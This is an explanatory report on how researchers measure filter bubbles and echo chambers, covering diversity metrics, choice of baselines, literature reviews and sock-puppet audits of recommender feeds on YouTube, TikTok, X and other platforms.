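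For ordinary users, "demand" can mean what people react to or what they say they want. Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, asked Twitter users about posts from their algorithmic and chronological feeds. Users only slightly preferred the algorithm's choices overall, and they liked its political choices less than the political posts in the chronological feed. The political posts it chose tended to be angrier and more hostile to the other side. Yet Twitter's tests had shown that people spent more time on the site with the algorithmic feed. The distinction between reactions and stated wants is less useful for understanding the extremist viewers on YouTube, because many of them had subscribed, which is one of the most deliberate choices the site offers.

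## What counts as a narrower feed, and compared with what

Whether a person's news counts as narrow depends partly on what researchers measure, because people can read more outlets while reading about fewer topics.

Ofcom's *Measuring the diversity of news content online* (2025) found this pattern in Britain. Ofcom, the country's communications regulator, bought a month of browsing records from autumn 2021, covering about 8,500 people, and grouped nearly 58,000 headlines from 23 news outlets into 106 topics. It then estimated how varied a person's news would be if they reached all of it by the same route, on a scale from 0 (the least varied in the sample) to 1 (the most varied).

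| How the person reaches news | Topic diversity | Outlet diversity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Directly | 0.66 | 0.11 |
| Through social media | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Through search engines | 0.19 | 0.80 |

The outlet figures match Fletcher and Nielsen's earlier British results. The topic figures show the opposite pattern, perhaps because a news site's home page covers many subjects, whereas someone who searches has already picked one. Ofcom could see only the articles people opened on news sites, not what social media feeds displayed, and it stresses that its findings are correlations.

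The estimates also compare different people, as in the example of Anna and Ben, which may be why they conflict with Kiddle and colleagues' result for topics. Ofcom cites a German study by Jürgens and Stark in which the same person's news became more diverse when they used such services more, yet heavy users of search and some social media had less diverse news than light users.

### Measuring one feed

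The simplest measure of narrowness is the share of the feed taken up by its largest topic. A figure such as 70% cooking is easy to understand, but it doesn't show how the rest of the feed is divided. The other 30% could be all football, or 10% each of football, music and politics.

Entropy, the measure Ofcom used, takes every topic's share into account:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of topic $i$. The result, in bits, measures how hard it is to predict the topic of an item picked at random. A feed with one topic has an entropy of 0. An even feed of four topics has 2 bits, because two yes-or-no questions are enough to find out which topic an item belongs to. For a feed with shares of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10%, the calculation is:

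$$0.7\times 0.515 + 3\times 0.1\times 3.322 \approx 1.36 \text{ bits}$$

Raising 2 to this power gives about 2.6, so the feed is as varied as one divided evenly among 2.6 topics. The feed with 70% cooking and 30% football has an entropy of 0.88 bits, equivalent to an even split among about 1.8 topics.

These figures depend on how finely researchers divide the topics. Suppose a feed is split equally among food, sport, music and politics. If those are the only categories, the feed has 2 bits, the maximum possible. If researchers split each category into four and the feed contains only one subcategory of each, such as football within sport, it still has 2 bits, but the maximum is now 4. *Quantifying the Potential to Escape Filter Bubbles* cites a study by Sukiennik, Gao and Li in which filter bubbles became stronger as the categories became more detailed.

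Entropy is also unreliable for people who read little. Anyone who opens a single article scores 0, whatever their interests. Ofcom therefore excluded people who had opened fewer than ten articles, which removed more than half of its sample.

Entropy also treats all topics as equally different. Average dissimilarity avoids this problem by taking the mean difference across all pairs of items. In an example with invented headlines, Ofcom gives a story about fuel prices a similarity of 0.21 to one about traffic restrictions, but only 0.02 to one about the Russian army. The dissimilarities are 1 minus these values, or 0.79 and 0.98, whereas entropy is 1 bit for either pair if each headline is its own topic. When Ofcom repeated its analysis with average distances between headlines, people who relied on social media and search again had less varied news.

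### Topics and viewpoints

A feed that covers tax, schools, policing and farming entirely from one party's point of view has high topic diversity and low viewpoint diversity. A feed that is all about immigration but includes every side of the argument has the reverse.

Topic measures also don't account for how much a topic matters to democracy. The largest topic in Ofcom's data was the reality show *Married at First Sight*, ahead of Westminster politics. If a reader who had not been reading about the show replaced all their political news with an equal amount of coverage of it, the entropy of their topic mix would stay the same.

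Researchers who followed real users of two western European news websites found that topic diversity and political diversity can change separately. Their paper, *How should we measure filter bubbles?* (2023), reports a small fall in the diversity of topics recommended to users in the first weeks after they signed up, but no evidence of a fall in political diversity. This gives some support to the critics' general argument, but none to Pariser's prediction that people would stop seeing the other side's politics.

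### One person's feed and differences between people

Ofcom gives the example of a news aggregator with two users, one interested in politics and the other in sport. If the aggregator shows each user only their favourite subject, it covers both subjects overall, but each person sees only one.

Entropy can separate the variety within each feed from the differences between feeds. Suppose one user's feed has shares of 70/10/10/10 across four topics and another's has 10/70/10/10. Each feed has an entropy of 1.357 bits. Combining them gives shares of 40/40/10/10, with an entropy of 1.722 bits. The increase of 0.365 bits measures how much the feeds differ. If both users had the same favourite topic, each feed would be just as narrow, but the increase would be zero.

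Pariser feared feeds that were narrow and different from one another. In Chaney and colleagues' simulation, users instead became more alike, which would look like an improvement if we measured only the differences between people.

Segregation measures cover only differences between groups, often by looking at who reads each article. If only conservatives read one set of articles and only liberals read another, segregation is complete, even if everyone reads about dozens of subjects. Ofcom cites two studies, by González-Bailón and colleagues and by Levy, that found that news articles people visited on Facebook were more segregated than news sites they visited directly. This doesn't show that any individual read more narrowly.

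### Choosing a baseline

Suppose the user with the 70/10/10/10 feed had subscribed to accounts that would have given them an 85/5/5/5 mix. That mix has an entropy of 0.85 bits, equivalent to about 1.8 equally common topics. The feed has 1.36 bits, so critics can accurately call it narrower than an even mix, and sceptics can accurately call it wider than the user's own choices.

Researchers use several baselines, and each suits a different question.

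| Baseline | Question |
| --- | --- |
| Random items from the platform | How far does the feed depart from everything on offer? |
| The most popular items | What changes when users stop getting the same list? |
| A chronological feed | What do ranking and outside recommendations change for someone who follows the same accounts? |
| All posts from the user's subscriptions | Which of the posts the user signed up for does the platform favour? |
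| The same user's feed earlier | Has the feed changed? |

A random selection is an even mix only if the platform has equal amounts of everything. If 60% of its videos are music, a random feed will be mostly music. Almost any useful recommender will also look narrow compared with a random selection, because people don't want to see items at random.

Comparing a personalised feed with a list of popular items separates the effect of personalisation from that of selection in general, but the list can be narrow too. During a World Cup it may be mostly football, which would make a personalised feed look broad. News editors' choices are a similar baseline. According to Ofcom, Möller and colleagues compared several recommender systems with the editors of a Dutch newspaper and found that the algorithms offered a wider range of topics.

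In a chronological feed, the accounts that post most take up the most space. If someone follows 19 friends who each post once a day and a news site that posts 81 times, the site supplies 81% of the feed. Compared with that feed, one ranked by an algorithm that limits repetition will seem broader.

Comparing a feed with everything posted by the accounts a user follows avoids some of these problems. Ofcom reports Levy's finding that Facebook seemed to show people more from outlets they agreed with than from those they disagreed with, even when they followed both. But followed accounts are a weaker guide to people's own choices on TikTok, where following matters less.

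Critics say a feedback loop narrows a user's feed over time, so the natural baseline is the same user's earlier feed. In *PersonaAct* (2026), which tested Chinese video platforms with simulated users, content diversity fell by 20% for one persona and 40% for another after 800 interactions. Some decline is expected, though, because a recommender has to show new users a wide range of content before it can predict what they like. The range of news can also narrow for everyone at once, as it does before an election.

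### What users can report about their feeds

Some researchers ask people about their feeds. Opariuc-Dan, Tasențe and Popescu (2026), in *Scroll. Like. Divide. The filter bubble effect on electoral perceptions*, surveyed 451 Romanian Facebook users in March and April 2025, before an election. In their questionnaire, Bubblemetrix, people rate statements from 1 to 5, such as "I feel that opinions in the feed reinforce my existing beliefs". Its four scales cover awareness of the algorithm, variety of sources, agreement with one's own views, and repeated engagement.

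A statistical model sorted the respondents into three groups. One group, younger than average, scored high on all four scales, including awareness of the algorithm. Opariuc-Dan and colleagues conclude that knowing about personalisation doesn't protect people from it.

They also call this group the largest, but their own figures are consistent only if it was the smallest, at about 7% of the sample, or 33 people. Its members averaged almost two standard deviations above the mean for repeated engagement, while the other two groups averaged 0.08 above and 0.32 below. If the high scorers had made up half the sample, the overall average would have been far above zero, but standardised scores always average zero. High scores on every scale could also come from people who tend to agree with any statement in a questionnaire.

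Unlike browsing records, a questionnaire can record what people notice about their feeds and whether they also listen to the radio or read newspapers. But respondents don't know what the platform left out. Opariuc-Dan and colleagues had no record of what Facebook showed their respondents and surveyed them only once, so they can't establish that anyone's feed was narrow, that it had become narrower, or that Facebook was responsible. They also can't tell how common each group is among Romanians, because they recruited people through shared links and only 6.8% of those who opened the survey finished it.

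The questionnaire originally had a fifth scale, for exposure to echo chambers. Opariuc-Dan and colleagues dropped it because people's answers to its statements were inconsistent with one another.

### What reviews of the research find

Researchers define and measure filter bubbles in different ways. Stray, Thorburn and Bengani list several definitions in *From "Filter Bubbles", "Echo Chambers", and "Rabbit Holes" to "Feedback Loops"* (2023). Pariser's is "a unique universe of information for each of us", while Nguyen's is an information network that leaves out relevant voices. Some studies have measured the time people spend on news sites from the opposing side, and others the average political slant of YouTube's recommendations. Average slant is a poor measure of variety, since a feed split between the far left and the far right can have the same average as a centrist one.

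In *What Are Filter Bubbles Really?* (2022), Michiels, Leysen and colleagues agree with Bruns that researchers' results contrast because the original idea was vague. They propose a testable definition. As Stray and colleagues quote it, a technological filter bubble is a decrease over time in the diversity of a user's recommendations, "in any dimension of diversity", that results from choices made by the recommender's stakeholders. This definition excludes a feed that is narrow from the first day and stays that way, although critics would surely object to such a feed.

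The phrase "any dimension" makes the definition easy to meet. A feed that lost topics while gaining outlets and viewpoints would count as a filter bubble. A researcher who ran 20 independent tests, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, would have a 64% chance of finding at least one decline that wasn't real. Researchers should therefore choose their measure before looking at the data.

Studies of filter bubbles still measure different things. In *Are We Studying the Same Filter Bubble?*, Albert, Leysen and colleagues (2026) found 116 relevant studies and analysed 40. Some measured what the recommender shows, others what users click or consume, and others what users come to prefer. These can differ greatly, as Robertson and colleagues found when they compared the news sites Google showed people with the ones those people opened. Albert and colleagues also found that researchers focus on the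 algorithm much more than on interface design or the supply of items.

Hartmann, Wang and colleagues (2024) reviewed 129 studies in *A Systematic Review of Echo Chamber Research* and classed 69 as supporting the existence of echo chambers, 34 as mixed and 25 as offering little or no support. Studies that mapped who interacts with whom usually found like-minded clusters, while surveys, most of which covered people's whole media diet, tended not to find echo chambers. A person who reposts only members of their own party but watches the evening news could be inside an echo chamber by one method and outside it by the other. Two maps of the same platform can also give different results. One study of Catalan parliamentarians on Twitter found separate camps in their network of relations but not in their retweets.

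Most of the studies that Hartmann and colleagues reviewed support the existence of echo chambers, but this majority is weak evidence for filter bubbles. Hartmann and colleagues treat the two as a single concept, and only eight of the studies focused on recommender systems. They also warn that studies with negative results may be harder to publish.

### The minimum evidence for a filter bubble

To support a claim that a platform creates filter bubbles, a study has to show that users' feeds became less diverse over time, that they lost more diversity than feeds in a stated baseline, and that personalisation caused the difference.

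Suppose researchers randomly assign new users to a personalised feed or to a list of popular items. Both groups start at 1.90 bits. After three months the personalised feeds average 1.36 bits. The popular list has also narrowed, to 1.70, because an election has crowded out other news. The effect of personalisation is:

$$(1.36-1.90)-(1.70-1.90) = -0.34 \text{ bits}$$

A study of the personalised feeds alone would have reported a fall of 0.54 bits and attributed the election's effect to the recommender. Because assignment was random, comparing the groups only at the end would have given the right figure, but it would not have shown whether the gap opened gradually or existed from the first day.

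Stray and colleagues would also require a change in what users think, and ask what the problem is if their views stay the same. A change in views is better treated as a separate claim, because someone whose feed stops carrying local news may miss a vote on closing the nearest hospital even if none of their opinions change.

Even the experiment above can't show whether users wanted the narrower feed. If someone loses interest in football and the recommender stops showing it, the personalised feed narrows while the popular list doesn't. Personalisation caused the difference, but it was following a change in the user's interests.

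## What test accounts find on YouTube, TikTok and X

A test account's interests change only when researchers change them, so a change of taste can't explain why its feed narrows.

### How researchers run an audit

In most of these audits, researchers create new accounts and train each one by having it watch or like chosen content. The accounts then scroll through the feed and react to each item according to a rule. People or a language model label the items that appeared, and the researchers compare the results with those of control accounts run at the same time with different training or none.

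*When 'For You' Isn't for You* shows roughly how quickly a TikTok account can be trained. Its researchers ran the app on software that imitates a phone. One account searched for cooking, watched 25 of the results, then went through 200 videos on the For You page, watching those about cooking and skipping the rest. Cooking made up 44.5% of the 200 videos, compared with 8.5% for an account that skipped everything. With the same procedure, sports betting reached 44.5% and fitness 38%, compared with 1.5% each in the control feeds.

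The researchers also found a way to copy accounts. They recorded the messages the app sent to TikTok about what an account had watched, altered them to look as if they came from a new account, and sent them again. TikTok then recommended about as many cooking videos to the copies as to the original. After copying an account, researchers can make the copies behave differently and compare their feeds.

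### YouTube before 2023

YouTube was the most common subject of early audits because its data interface made recommendations easy to collect. That is no longer true, according to *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*. For *Auditing YouTube’s recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*, Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues (2023) ran 100,000 test accounts. These were actually browsers that never signed in, but YouTube could recognise them by their cookies.

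To score a video's politics, they looked at which well-known partisan figures the people who had tweeted it followed. If $R$ is the number of right-wing figures and $L$ the number of left-wing ones, then:

$$\text{slant} = \frac{R-L}{R+L}$$

A video whose sharers followed 30 right-wing figures and 10 left-wing ones scores 0.5. Haroon and colleagues called videos "very right" at 0.6 or above and "very left" below −0.6, with three categories in between. Each account watched 100 videos from one category, spending 30 seconds on each.

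The first recommendation on the home page was very left for 58.0% of the very-left accounts and very right for 65.5% of the very-right ones. Across the eight recommendations visible without scrolling, the figures fell to 33.6% and 48.0%. About 16% of the first recommendations to very-left accounts came from the right, and about 8% of those to very-right accounts came from the left.

Haroon and colleagues also trained some accounts on Fox News alone. The first recommendation was almost always right-leaning, but only 21 of the 176 home-page recommendations came from Fox News, so YouTube was doing more than repeating familiar channels. The French models of link-sharing produced the same kind of political sorting.

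To look for rabbit holes, each account started from one of its training videos and followed the "up next" recommendation 20 times. The changes in average slant were tiny, from −0.75 to −0.79 for the very-left videos recommended to very-left accounts and from 0.77 to 0.79 for the very-right videos recommended to very-right accounts. However, the very-right accounts got 37% more very-right videos at the end of the trail than at the start, while the very-left accounts had no lasting increase in very-left videos.

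Haroon and colleagues also checked the recommendations against lists of 4,150 "problematic" channels. These channels supplied 1.2% of recommendations at the first step and 2.5% at the tenth, and 36.1% of accounts received at least one recommendation from them. There were about 90,000 such recommendations in total, or roughly two and a half for each account that got any. They were spread thinly across many accounts, unlike the concentrated viewing that Chen and colleagues found among real people.

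The lists make these figures hard to interpret. They include QAnon and white-identity channels, but also socialist and religious conservative ones, so many of the recommendations may have been fairly harmless. But the lists covered a smaller share of the channels later in the trail, so they probably missed some extremist ones near the end.

The audit also found that accounts trained on centrist videos got a right-leaning first recommendation 44% of the time and a centrist one 30% of the time. Another YouTube audit reported the opposite, a left-leaning bias. Haroon and colleagues had finished collecting data by August 2022, and YouTube has since put new models into production, so neither result is strong evidence of how the site behaves today.

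### Politics, climate change and cooking on TikTok

Pecher, Tuna and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*, ran 68 accounts for up to 16 days and collected more than 80,000 different videos. They did most of the work in September 2025 and the rest in January 2026, using servers in the United States. The accounts simulated interest in US politics, vaccines, climate change or the theory that the Earth is flat, with equal numbers on each side of each topic. Cooking served as a neutral comparison.

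For training, an account searched for phrases such as "proof earth is flat" or "debunking flat earth theory" until it had watched, liked and bookmarked 25 videos that matched its side. After a day's wait, it spent about an hour a day on the For You page. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 classified each video as matching the account's interests or not, based on the video's description and audio transcript. The account watched, liked and bookmarked every match and skipped everything else after a second or two.

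Pecher and colleagues trained 32 accounts on both cooking and a contested topic. Videos that matched these interests quickly rose to about 70% of the feed, and nearly all of them were about cooking. After three days the researchers trained the accounts on the contested topic again, which made very little difference.

Another 32 accounts trained only on a contested topic, but they still watched and liked any cooking video TikTok showed them. Their feeds differed greatly by topic.

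| Topic | Videos on the topic seen by eight accounts |
| --- | --- |
| US politics | 5,117 |
| Flat Earth | 735 |
| Vaccines | 126 |
| Climate change | 6 |

From the second day, political and cooking videos made up almost all of the feed for accounts interested in US politics. Politics always had the larger share, and cooking had about a quarter. For accounts interested in the other topics, cooking videos came to dominate the feed, after about five days in the case of flat-Earth videos, and eventually made up around 80% of it.

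Cooking videos can't fully explain why the accounts saw so few climate videos. In the first days, most videos were about neither cooking nor climate change, and climate videos were almost absent even then. Lack of popularity doesn't explain the shortage well either, at least for vaccines, since the leading vaccine hashtags had about as many uses as the political ones. TikTok may be restricting climate and vaccine videos. When Pecher and colleagues tested their search phrases, the app often refused climate searches with a notice that the topic was unavailable. If so, the policy is indiscriminate, because half of the climate accounts were looking for videos that explain or defend climate science, and they também saw almost none.

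Pecher and colleagues call the shift to cooking a "neutralising effect" and consider it good. It keeps people away from false claims about vaccines, but a feed that is 80% cooking is just as narrow as one that is 80% politics, and a person who wanted to learn about climate change no longer sees anything about it. This fits Pariser's prediction about important but unpleasant subjects, though the cause can't be that people are reluctant to press "Like", because these accounts liked every climate video of the kind they were looking for.

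Some of the narrowness comes from the test's design. The accounts liked only cooking and one other subject, so TikTok had no evidence of other interests. Still, food seems to produce narrow feeds in other tests too. According to *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026), a 2025 audit called ClipMind found that TikTok recommended increasingly similar videos to accounts with broad interests such as food or beauty.

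The US politics accounts were mostly shown content from their own side, and the balance stayed steady over the 15 days. Reset.Tech Australia's *Recommender Systems and Political Content* describes a similar pattern before the referendum on an Indigenous Voice to Parliament. Three of its four TikTok accounts had one-sided feeds within 400 videos, and both of its X accounts did within about 300 posts. Six accounts are too few to show how common this is.

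In January 2026, Pecher and colleagues ran four more accounts that watched videos for and against Donald Trump equally. Over nine days, the share of partisan videos in their feeds that opposed him rose from roughly 85% to 90%. The 2024 election audit of TikTok found the opposite, a Republican skew. The anti-Trump skew may reflect the events of that month more than a lasting tendency in the recommender.

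Flat-Earth accounts trained on debunking videos saw an average of about eight videos each on the topic, so nearly all of the 735 went to the believer accounts. The believer accounts' feeds therefore filled with flat-Earth videos for several days before cooking videos replaced them.

### Two imitated people and three platforms

*PersonaAct* tried to make test accounts more lifelike by copying two real people, who let researchers record them browsing 1,719 short videos. Few people press "Like" on everything that interests them, and these two liked 6.5% of the videos and commented on or shared 0.3%. A program interviewed both of them about their habits and wrote a description of each, called a persona. The researchers then trained a model on the recordings and personas to predict how long each person would watch a given video.

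The audit's 20% and 40% falls in diversity come only from the Chinese video site Bilibili. The researchers measured diversity by counting the different categories in each stretch of 50 videos. The larger fall occurred with the persona that the model imitated badly. Its predictions of how long that person would watch each video were off by 19 seconds on average, when the person's average viewing time was 22 seconds, and an untrained language model did equally well. The real person might therefore not see a 40% fall on Bilibili.

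*Comparing Algorithmic Curation Across Social Media Platforms Using Sock Puppet Agents* (Caki, 2026), a University of Padua thesis, compared X, Bluesky and Truth Social (Trump's social network). Between December 2025 and May 2026, Caki ran left-leaning, right-leaning and neutral accounts on these platforms and collected 350,327 posts. An untrained account's feed was 20.7% political on X, 35.5% on Bluesky and 78.5% on Truth Social.

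Training did not remove these differences. Truth Social's feed stayed heavily political and right-leaning for every persona, including the left-leaning one. Bluesky's feed leaned strongly left from the start and changed only slightly with training. X's feed changed the most. It was right of centre before training, but a left-leaning persona moved it by more than one category on Caki's political scale.

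This supports the sceptics, because people choose which platform to join. A conservative who joins Truth Social gets a conservative feed before the recommender has any data on them. But recommenders may still contribute, because an audit of feeds can't separate the supply of posts from the way a site ranks them. The thesis also adds to the evidence for a tilt on X, since Caki collected most of the posts after X released its new system in January 2026.

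### Whether a narrowed feed widens again

A bubble that disappears after an evening of different videos is much less worrying than one that lasts for months. *PersonaAct* tested this by letting each simulated user browse for 400 steps and then reversing its behaviour for another 400, so that it watched longest what it had previously skipped soonest. The researchers compared the mix of categories before and after, using a measure called the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If $P$ and $Q$ are the two mixes and $M$ is their average, then:

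$$\text{escape} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i P_i \log_2\frac{P_i}{M_i} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i Q_i \log_2\frac{Q_i}{M_i}$$

The score is 0 if the mix stays the same and 1 if the two mixes have no category in common. A feed that goes from all cooking to half cooking and half music scores 0.31. One that goes from all cooking to 80% cooking scores 0.11.

| Platform | First persona | Second persona |
| --- | --- | --- |
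| Bilibili | 0.34 | 0.27 |
| Douyin (TikTok's Chinese sister app) | 0.29 | 0.11 |
| Kuaishou | 0.27 | 0.24 |

The feeds changed only partly, even though the users had reversed their habits. The second persona's low score on Douyin suggests that its feed barely changed. It may have changed even less than the score suggests, because random variation between samples raises scores of this kind. Two samples of 400 videos from an unchanged feed with 100 equally common categories would typically score nearly 0.1. The study had no control account that kept its old habits, which would have shown how much of each score was due to chance.

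The measure also records any change, even from one narrow feed to another. A switch from all cooking to all boxing would score 1, the highest score. On Bilibili, the first persona's feed changed but hardly broadened. Comedy fell from 17.5% to about 6% and music took its place, while the ten most common categories made up 50.5% of the feed before the reversal and 51% after it.

In *An Audit of Misinformation Filter Bubbles on YouTube*, Tomlein, Pecher and colleagues (2021) tried to undo a filter bubble with debunking videos. In March 2021, their test accounts watched 40 videos promoting a conspiracy theory and then 40 debunking it, each for up to half an hour. The researchers ran this test ten times for each of five theories.

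For the theory that the US government was behind the 9/11 attacks, the share of recommendations promoting it rose from 14% to 43% after the test accounts watched conspiracy videos, then fell to 13% after they watched debunking videos. For false claims about vaccines, the share rose from 2% to 13%, and the mix of recommendations improved significantly after the debunking videos. On the other three topics (chemtrails, the flat Earth and faked moon landings), watching conspiracy videos didn't significantly shift recommendations towards them, so no filter bubble formed. Watching debunking videos still increased the share of debunking videos in the recommendations for two of these topics, from 16% to 48% for the flat Earth and from 3% to 19% for chemtrails.

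The recovery is probably less impressive than it looks. Tomlein and colleagues counted the recommendations YouTube displayed next to the video an account was watching, which was a conspiracy video at the end of the first phase and a debunking video at the end of the second. YouTube bases these recommendations partly on the current video, so they would have improved somewhat even if the account's history had no effect.

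### "Not interested"

Most platforms offer quicker ways to repair a feed than watching 40 debunking videos, and two audits have tested them. In *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, Liu, Wu and Resnick (2023) had 139 accounts watch 40 videos each on one of four topics, such as the alt-right or militant atheism. The topic's share of the home page rose from 2–11% to 20–37%. The researchers then had each account repeat one action 40 times to try to remove the topic.

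| Action | Average change in the topic's share of the home page |
| --- | --- |
| Press "Not interested" | −88% |
| Delete videos from the watch history | −77% |
| Press "Don't recommend channel" | −49% |
| Dislike videos already watched | −45% |
| Watch neutral news | −38% |
| Dislike recommended videos | −30% |
| Only refresh the page | +32% |

Each figure for a single topic is based on only 50 recommendations, so small differences mean little. But the button clearly worked better than watching something else, and pressing it takes a second instead of half an hour. None of the actions significantly changed the recommendations next to a video. Liu and colleagues always opened the same video to collect those recommendations, which is another reason to doubt how much of the improvement in Tomlein's audit came from the accounts' new history.

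In a survey of American YouTube users that Liu and colleagues ran alongside the audit, 44% did not know the button existed. Those who had used it rated its effectiveness at 3.4 out of 5, below "Don't recommend channel" at 4.1, although the button was the more effective of the two in the audit. "Don't recommend channel" may have worked better for real users. In a Mozilla field study that Liu and colleagues describe, volunteers pressed a single button that secretly triggered one of YouTube's own, and "Don't recommend channel" reduced similar suggestions the most.

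TikTok's "Not interested" button is hidden in the share menu or behind a long press. *When 'For You' Isn't for You* tested it with copies of one account that had been trained on cooking videos. Cooking made up 30.5% of the feed for copies that kept watching these videos, 16% for those that started skipping them, and 4.75% for those that marked them "Not interested", about the same as for an untrained account. The copies that used the button watched each video in full before pressing it, so pressing the button had a stronger effect than watching the video.

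The button worked less reliably in a longer experiment with cooking, fitness and sports betting. It beat skipping in 10 of 15 runs and did no better in the other five. The researchers then had some accounts start watching the unwanted topic again. The topic came back in 11 of 15 runs for accounts that had only skipped it, and in 5 of 15 for accounts that had used the button.

Whether such a return is a fault depends on the user. Someone who dropped cooking videos for a month and now enjoys them again would want them back. For someone trying to give up gambling, a single lapse could bring the betting videos back. Sports betting returned less often than cooking, in two runs after skipping and one after using the button, but if the videos return for even one account in five, the button is a poor safeguard for a person with an addiction.

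Both audits counted only the unwanted topic. They can't show whether a broad mix of topics or a single new one would replace it in a real person's feed, because the test accounts had no other interests for the platform to detect.

### Written requests and feeds without profiling

Platforms have begun to let people describe what they want in their own words. On 13 October 2026, Meta announced controls for Facebook that use a language model to interpret these requests. Trattner explains in *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?* (2026) that recommendations can change within the same session, but Facebook combines the request with the signals it already has. Instagram lets people reset their recommendations, then starts personalising again based on what they do next. TikTok has sliders for topics but says they don't remove a topic entirely.

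Trattner, who studies news recommenders, asks what happens when a user's request conflicts with their later behaviour. A user might ask for fewer disaster videos and then watch one to the end because it is frightening. If Facebook treats the request as one signal among many, enough of this viewing could outweigh it. The returning topics on TikTok suggest this risk is real, though nobody has yet published a test of the new Facebook controls. Trattner wants a pause or removal to last for a stated time unless the user deliberately changes it.

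Article 27 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to explain the main factors in their recommendations and how users can influence them. Article 38 requires the largest platforms and search engines to offer at least one version of each recommender that does not rely on profiling, which means building an automated picture of the individual user. Neither article gives users a general right to reset a feed, though the European Commission's voluntary 2025 guidelines on protecting minors recommend complete and permanent resets.

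A feed without profiling can't contain a filter bubble, since nothing in it is personalised. It can still be narrow, because the law lets the platform decide what replaces the profile. It can also lean politically. In Caki's audit, X's feed leaned right for accounts that had given it no signals. Those accounts still had a personalised feed in principle, so the result is only a hint of what the Article 38 feed would contain. Like the "Not interested" button, the Article 38 feed helps only people who find it and switch it on.

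### How far the accounts resemble people

Nearly all of these accounts were new, so their feeds may look broader than those of people who have used a platform for more than a year. *Rabble-Rousers* presents this as an advantage, because a new account shows the recommender's starting point without the influence of a user's past activity. Test accounts are therefore better suited to detecting a tilt in recommendations than to measuring how narrow a long-standing user's feed has become.

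Test accounts also behave more consistently than people do. Haroon's accounts followed every "up next" recommendation, and Pecher's liked and bookmarked every video on their topics, while the two people behind *PersonaAct* liked about one video in 15. Steady, strong signals probably make a feed narrow faster than it would for a person who is distracted, bored or sharing a phone with a child. Test accounts probably also escape a narrow feed faster, since few people would press a button 40 times in a row.

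Labelling errors matter most when a topic is rare. Eight accounts with an average share of Pecher's 80,000 videos would have seen more than 9,000. If GPT-4.1 had wrongly labelled 1% of these as about vaccines, that would account for over 90 of the 126 vaccine videos it reported. In tests, its accuracy on that topic was 95% and its mistakes on topics were false positives, so many of the vaccine videos could be errors, as could all six about climate change. Such errors could not account for the 5,117 political videos, so the contrast between the topics would remain.

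The opposite error, failing to label a relevant video, makes a feed look broader than it is. The model that labelled cooking videos for *When 'For You' Isn't for You* missed about a fifth of them in a test. If it missed as many on the For You page, the true share of cooking was closer to 54% than to the measured 44.5%. Such errors also change the feed itself, because the account skipped the videos that the model missed and so gave TikTok a weaker signal of interest in cooking than the researchers intended.

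### Accounts run by language models

Morosini and colleagues used a language model, GPT-4o, instead of scripts to control their accounts. They gave it 14 personas, taking age, sex, race, education and home city from census data and political outlook from a Pew Research Center typology. A persona might be a retired religious conservative in a small city. Given a persona and a post from X, the model chose whether to like the post, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it.

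Each persona controlled 80 accounts. Of these, 20 had profiles that matched the persona. The other 60 each differed in one detail that X could see or guess: 20 showed a different age, 20 had a name of a different gender, and 20 connected from a different place. The model's instructions stayed the same, so an account with an older birth date still reacted like the younger persona.

Averaged over all personas, these details had almost no reliable effect on what X's algorithm added to the feed. They did have an effect for some personas, but the direction varied, so a change of gender or place might bring one persona more left-leaning posts and another fewer. Of 252 comparisons, 26 were statistically significant, about twice as many as chance would produce.

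Every account also used both of X's feeds, in sessions of about ten minutes. The table shows how much more or less common each kind of post was in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one.

| Kind of post | Left-leaning accounts | Right-leaning accounts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Political | +18.1% | +8.7% |
| Right-leaning | +22.3% | +24.5% |
| Left-leaning | −1.4% (not significant) | −17.0% |
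| Polarising | +36.9% | +25.8% |
| Toxic | +80.3% | −4.0% (not significant) |

The increase in right-leaning posts is a tilt, while the loss of left-leaning posts affected only right-leaning accounts, as in a filter bubble. X seems to have produced both, so an audit that looked for only one would have missed the other. The percentages are relative, and some start from a small base. For example, toxic posts made up 3.9% of the average chronological feed, and an average increase of 39% brought them to about 5.4%.

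The chronological feed is not a fully neutral baseline here, because X's recommendations had already influenced it. Before the experiment, each account chose whom to follow from X's page of suggestions. Right-leaning posts were more than twice as common as left-leaning ones in the chronological feed.

Language models only partly solve the problem of making test accounts realistic. The researchers told the model to act on at least one in every five posts, which is more than many people do. Accounts with the same persona also made nearly identical decisions, so the 1,120 accounts represent only 14 kinds of user. Each account saw only about 180 posts on X over 24 days.

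If GPT-4o misrepresents how a religious conservative behaves, the comparison between two ages is still fair, because both accounts share the error. The error affects the table above more, because X learned from what GPT-4o liked. Morosini and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that new accounts may be treated differently from old ones. Counterfactual bots avoid the need to invent a user by starting from a real person's viewing history.

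## Separating the algorithm's effect from the user's choices

Researchers built counterfactual bots to deal with a problem that affects most of the evidence so far. Suppose 80% of the videos a person watches are about boxing. The app may have offered an even mix from which the person picked out the boxing, or it may have offered little else. Let $m$ be boxing's share of the videos on offer and $w$ its share of the videos watched. If the person is $r$ times as likely to watch an offered boxing video as any other, then:

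$$\frac{w}{1-w} = r \times \frac{m}{1-m}$$

A share of 80% means odds of 4 to 1. Those odds could come from an even menu and a person four times as keen on boxing, or from a menu that is 80% boxing and a person with no preference. A viewing log contains only $w$, so it can't distinguish the two cases.

Some browser extensions also record the menu, which gives $m$ and $r$ for that day. But Tuesday's menu depends on what the person watched on Monday, and the person's taste for boxing may depend on years of earlier menus. To measure the recommender's effect, researchers need to know what the same person would have watched without it, which nobody can observe.

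Counting clicks on recommendations doesn't separate the algorithm's effect from the user's choices. *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data* (2015) gives the example of an Amazon customer who looks for winter gloves, notices a recommended hat and clicks on it. The click is counted as the recommender's effect, though the customer might have searched for a hat anyway. Estimates based on such counts had put recommenders' share of site activity at 10 to 30%, which is probably too high.

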